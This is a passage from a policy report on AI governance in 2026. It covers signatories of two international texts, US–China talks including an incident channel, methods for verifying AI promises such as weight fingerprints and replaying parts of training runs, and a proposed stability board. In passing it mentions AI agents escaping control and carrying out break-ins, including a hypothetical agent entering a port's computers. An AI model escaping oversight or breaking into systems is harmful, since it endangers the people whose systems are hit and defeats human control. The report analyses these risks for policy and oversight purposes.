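Twenty-four countries signed at least one of the two texts. The United States, China and India signed neither. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada signed both, and only South Korea and the United States signed neither, if the Commission's signature counts for the EU. Britain, France and Japan may have found the Paris text easier to sign because it includes no new institution or thresholds, though neither text gives their reasons.

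The nine companies in Paris were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers were absent. The repository could still include tests of their models, but these companies have not promised to help.

### What the United States and China agreed

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

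They formalized those talks when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

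The American and Chinese accounts of the talks differ in emphasis. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China's summary stressed that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that the White House presented the new term as an agreement, whereas China said only that it respected the American wording. Trump made the talks sound less important than his officials did, telling reporters that China wanted to stop American progress and that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject.

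An incident channel suits rivals because one can warn the other that an agent has escaped without revealing how it was built. But neither government has announced what counts as an incident, who will receive a warning, or how soon one side must tell the other. A practice message would settle some of these questions. In a drill, an American company could report that its agent had entered a Chinese port's computers, and the two offices could find out how long the warning takes to reach the port and whether the operator can act on it.

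Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected. Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit there that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that, according to China, Trump also called for cooperation, but that China's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

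Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, reported a more definite result the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone that picks a single target, while the second might cover only the start of an attack. Nobody can tell which the governments meant until they publish a text.

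In the same interview, Bessent said the American lead over "dangerous" Chinese models was the best defence against their use in cyberattacks. The two governments are thus trying to manage a few shared dangers while competing for the lead.

### What verification would have to check

The Call's signatories want an institution that can enable verification, and those in Paris named it as an area where they urgently need results. Neither group explained what verifiers would look for. Nuclear inspections are only partly comparable. Inspectors can detect that uranium has been removed by weighing what is left, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds it there learns nothing about copies elsewhere.

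Checkers therefore have to look at other things, depending on the promise.

| Promise | What a checker has to establish | Possible means | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before release | The tested model is the one on sale | A digital fingerprint of the weights | The company changes the filters or tools around the model |
| No undeclared large training run | Where the chips are and how they are used | Sales records, electricity use, sensors, inspections | A hidden data centre, or many small ones |
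| A declared run is as described | The developer's records match the real training | Repeating random parts of the run | High cost, and small differences between computers |
| Reports of serious incidents | The company has left nothing out | Sealed logs, victims' records, whistleblowers | Breaches that nobody noticed |
| A human in military decisions | A person really made the choice | Records and joint exercises | A software update removes the step |

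A model's digital fingerprint, like the short code that protects a file's provenance data, no longer matches if anyone changes even one of the model's weights. A tester records the fingerprint on the day of the test, and a checker later compares it with the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers. Some chips can sign a statement about the software they have loaded, so the checker would not need to visit. But a matching fingerprint confirms only that the model is the same one that was tested, and the test may have missed a dangerous ability.

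Finding a secret training run is harder. If a state has 50 large data centres and inspectors visit 10 of them at random each month, a month-long run in one of them has a 20 per cent chance of a visit. To reach 90 per cent, inspectors would have to visit 45 a month. Permanent sensors would make more sense. A site with 10,000 chips, each using 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, draws 15 megawatts, which a meter can record all year. The meter can't distinguish training from serving customers, but measuring the traffic between chips can help, because training a large model usually requires them to exchange far more data.

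When a developer has declared a training run, inspectors can check the run's records by repeating small parts of the training. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a fingerprint of each copy, so they can detect any later changes. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 50. If the inspectors pick 60 at random and repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, they have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one falsified interval. This would take roughly 6 per cent of the original run's computing power. The inspectors would also need access to the training data, or secure equipment that repeats the training without showing them the data.

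Incident reports need to be compared with outside evidence. Suppose a company reports 40 break-ins by its agents in a year, and victims independently discover 10, of which the company had reported 7. The company has apparently reported about 70 per cent of break-ins, which suggests a total of about 57. The real number is probably higher, because victims and companies tend to notice the same break-ins. Victims can also miss a break-in entirely, as happened in the Medicare case.

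The promise about military decisions may be the hardest to check. An inspector could see that a weapon has an operator's button, but not whether the next software update would let it fire without one. Even if the button works, an operator with two seconds to approve the computer's choice can hardly make a real decision. Nuclear states have lived with unverified promises before. Such a promise can still influence how armed forces train and what they buy, but neither side should assume the other will keep it.

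Bucknall and colleagues rated verification among the safest areas for rivals to work on together. The methods for fingerprints and repeated runs could be ready before there is an agreement to check, so governments would know which promises are worth negotiating.

### A board modelled on banking

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, want a "global technology stability board". Solomon said on 3 December that the world needed such a body "very quickly", days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. When asked whether the board would definitely be created, he said only that Canada was working with its allies (Global News, 2026).

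The model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the EU and 24 countries, including the United States and China. They look for weaknesses in the financial system, agree on standards with specialist bodies, and publish reviews of one another's progress. Each year the board names about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and national regulators make these banks hold extra capital. The board cannot fine a bank or overrule a government.

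A version for AI could name the few developers whose systems could cause harm across borders, and recommend that they undergo stricter testing and report incidents faster. Countries would then write the recommendations into their own laws. This would suit governments that don't want a global regulator, and it would be much faster to set up than a treaty.

Bank regulators, however, already had the legal power to inspect banks and a common way to measure capital. Most AI safety institutes have no legal power to inspect AI companies, and no government has a common way to measure dangerous capabilities. The banking model also has limits in a crisis. When Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the list, failed in 2023, Switzerland arranged a takeover instead of using the emergency plan that regulators had prepared under the board's standards.

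The larger difficulty is that the G20 created the original board with strong American support. Without the United States, an AI board could study and recommend, but it would have no authority over most of the leading developers. It might still be worth having if it ran an alert system for its members and gave them a common position when they buy AI.

### From Miami to the British presidency

The G20's leaders meet at Trump's resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). As host, the United States has cut 16 working groups to four tracks and put deregulation, energy and technological innovation first (NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). It has also excluded South Africa, a G20 member and a signatory of the Call, from this year's meetings (Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*). The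 summit is therefore unlikely to produce common safety rules, although Trump and Xi expect to meet there and could settle how their incident channel will work.

Britain takes over the presidency for 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its presidency, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement. On 1 December, EU ministers also called for a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

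Burnham is still far from a G20 agreement. Eight of the group's 19 member countries have signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. The other eleven include the United States, China, India and Russia, and the G20 works by consensus. An agreement with all of them would probably have to be narrow, such as Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Even that would be hard to verify, since the same model can help design a vaccine. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

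### What entered the list and what left

The table compares the topics of the Network's first meeting with the texts of autumn 2026.

| Area | San Francisco, November 2024 | Call for Control | US–China announcements | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content | Priority topic | No mention | No specific mention | No mention |
| Testing of models | Priority topic | Mandatory before release | No joint tests announced | Common framework and public repository |
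| Risk assessment | Priority topic | Evaluators need access to assess risks | Exchange of views | Part of the common framework |
| Capability thresholds | No shared limit | States meet when models cross them | None announced | No mention |
| Cyberattacks | No topic of its own | Break-ins cited as a reason | Incident channel could cover them | Named focus |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No topic of its own | No specific mention | No specific mention | Named focus |
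| Loss of control | No topic of its own | AI must stay under human control | Xi calls for human control | Named focus, with shutdown mechanisms |
| Incident reporting | No topic of its own | Shared reports | Bilateral channel | Alert systems and common classification |
| Verification | No topic of its own | Task for a possible institution | None announced | Urgent, but no method |
| Military use | No topic of its own | No specific mention | Human involvement, by the US account | No specific mention |
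| Liability | No topic of its own | No mention | None announced | Laws to clarify it |

Synthetic content is no longer on the leaders' list, but governments are still working on it. The EU, China and India now have binding rules on labels, which police and regulators can enforce without a summit for every case. Testing and risk assessment stayed on the list because every newer concern depends on them. The grave dangers on the Bletchley list, which were absent from the Network's topics, have returned, this time with promises about reporting and shutdown.

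Incident reporting is the only new area with some commitment in all three 2026 columns. That probably reflects the summer's break-ins as much as long-term planning. A reporting system is also cheaper and less sensitive than joint weapons tests, so even governments that oppose global rules can accept one.

### Binding rules, national control and promises without dates

The United States has reasons to oppose global rules besides protecting American companies. Kratsios told the Security Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and the UN's own scientific panel has found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Voters can also remove a government that regulates badly, but have little control over an international agency.

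But countries gain that understanding by examining the models, and most of the leading models are American. In the same month that Kratsios urged other governments to build their own expertise, his government was asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute. The United States objects to global bodies but is open to specific agreements that suit it. It has accepted an incident channel with China and, by Bessent's account, a limit on military use.

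Supporters of binding rules argue that voluntary promises put careful companies at a disadvantage, and that companies can withdraw them when competition gets harder, as Anthropic did with part of its safety policy. Binding rules do not have to be global. Eight of the Call's signatories are EU members, which already have the AI Act. The other twelve could require similar evidence from any company that sells a frontier model in their markets, and could all accept the same test report to keep costs down.

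Such rules would cover products but would do much less about a model that a company is still training or uses only on its own computers, as in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases. A foreign government can punish the damage afterwards, but only the country where the developer works can easily send in inspectors beforehand. To prevent the damage, other governments therefore need American law or cooperation for American developers, and Chinese law or cooperation for Chinese ones.

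It remains unclear whether declarations without deadlines change anything. The Seoul ministers did have a date in mind, hoping for proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025, but companies were still applying their own thresholds in 2026. Europe's rules on marking AI output had a date, fines and authorities to impose them, and about 190 organisations signed the accompanying code before the obligation began. Some of them might have marked their output anyway, but the comparison suggests that deadlines need penalties to be effective.

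Declarations can lead to practical work when an organization has the staff to do it. The leaders' session at Bletchley bound no one, but a year later three institutes were running the first joint test. By that standard, the Paris repository has the best prospects, because the Network's members already produce evaluations and have agreed on much of what a report should contain. The alert system could start with a list of duty officers and a first exercise, neither of which needs a treaty. Liability and verification have no comparable group to work on them, so they are the least likely to lead to practical work unless a government takes charge.
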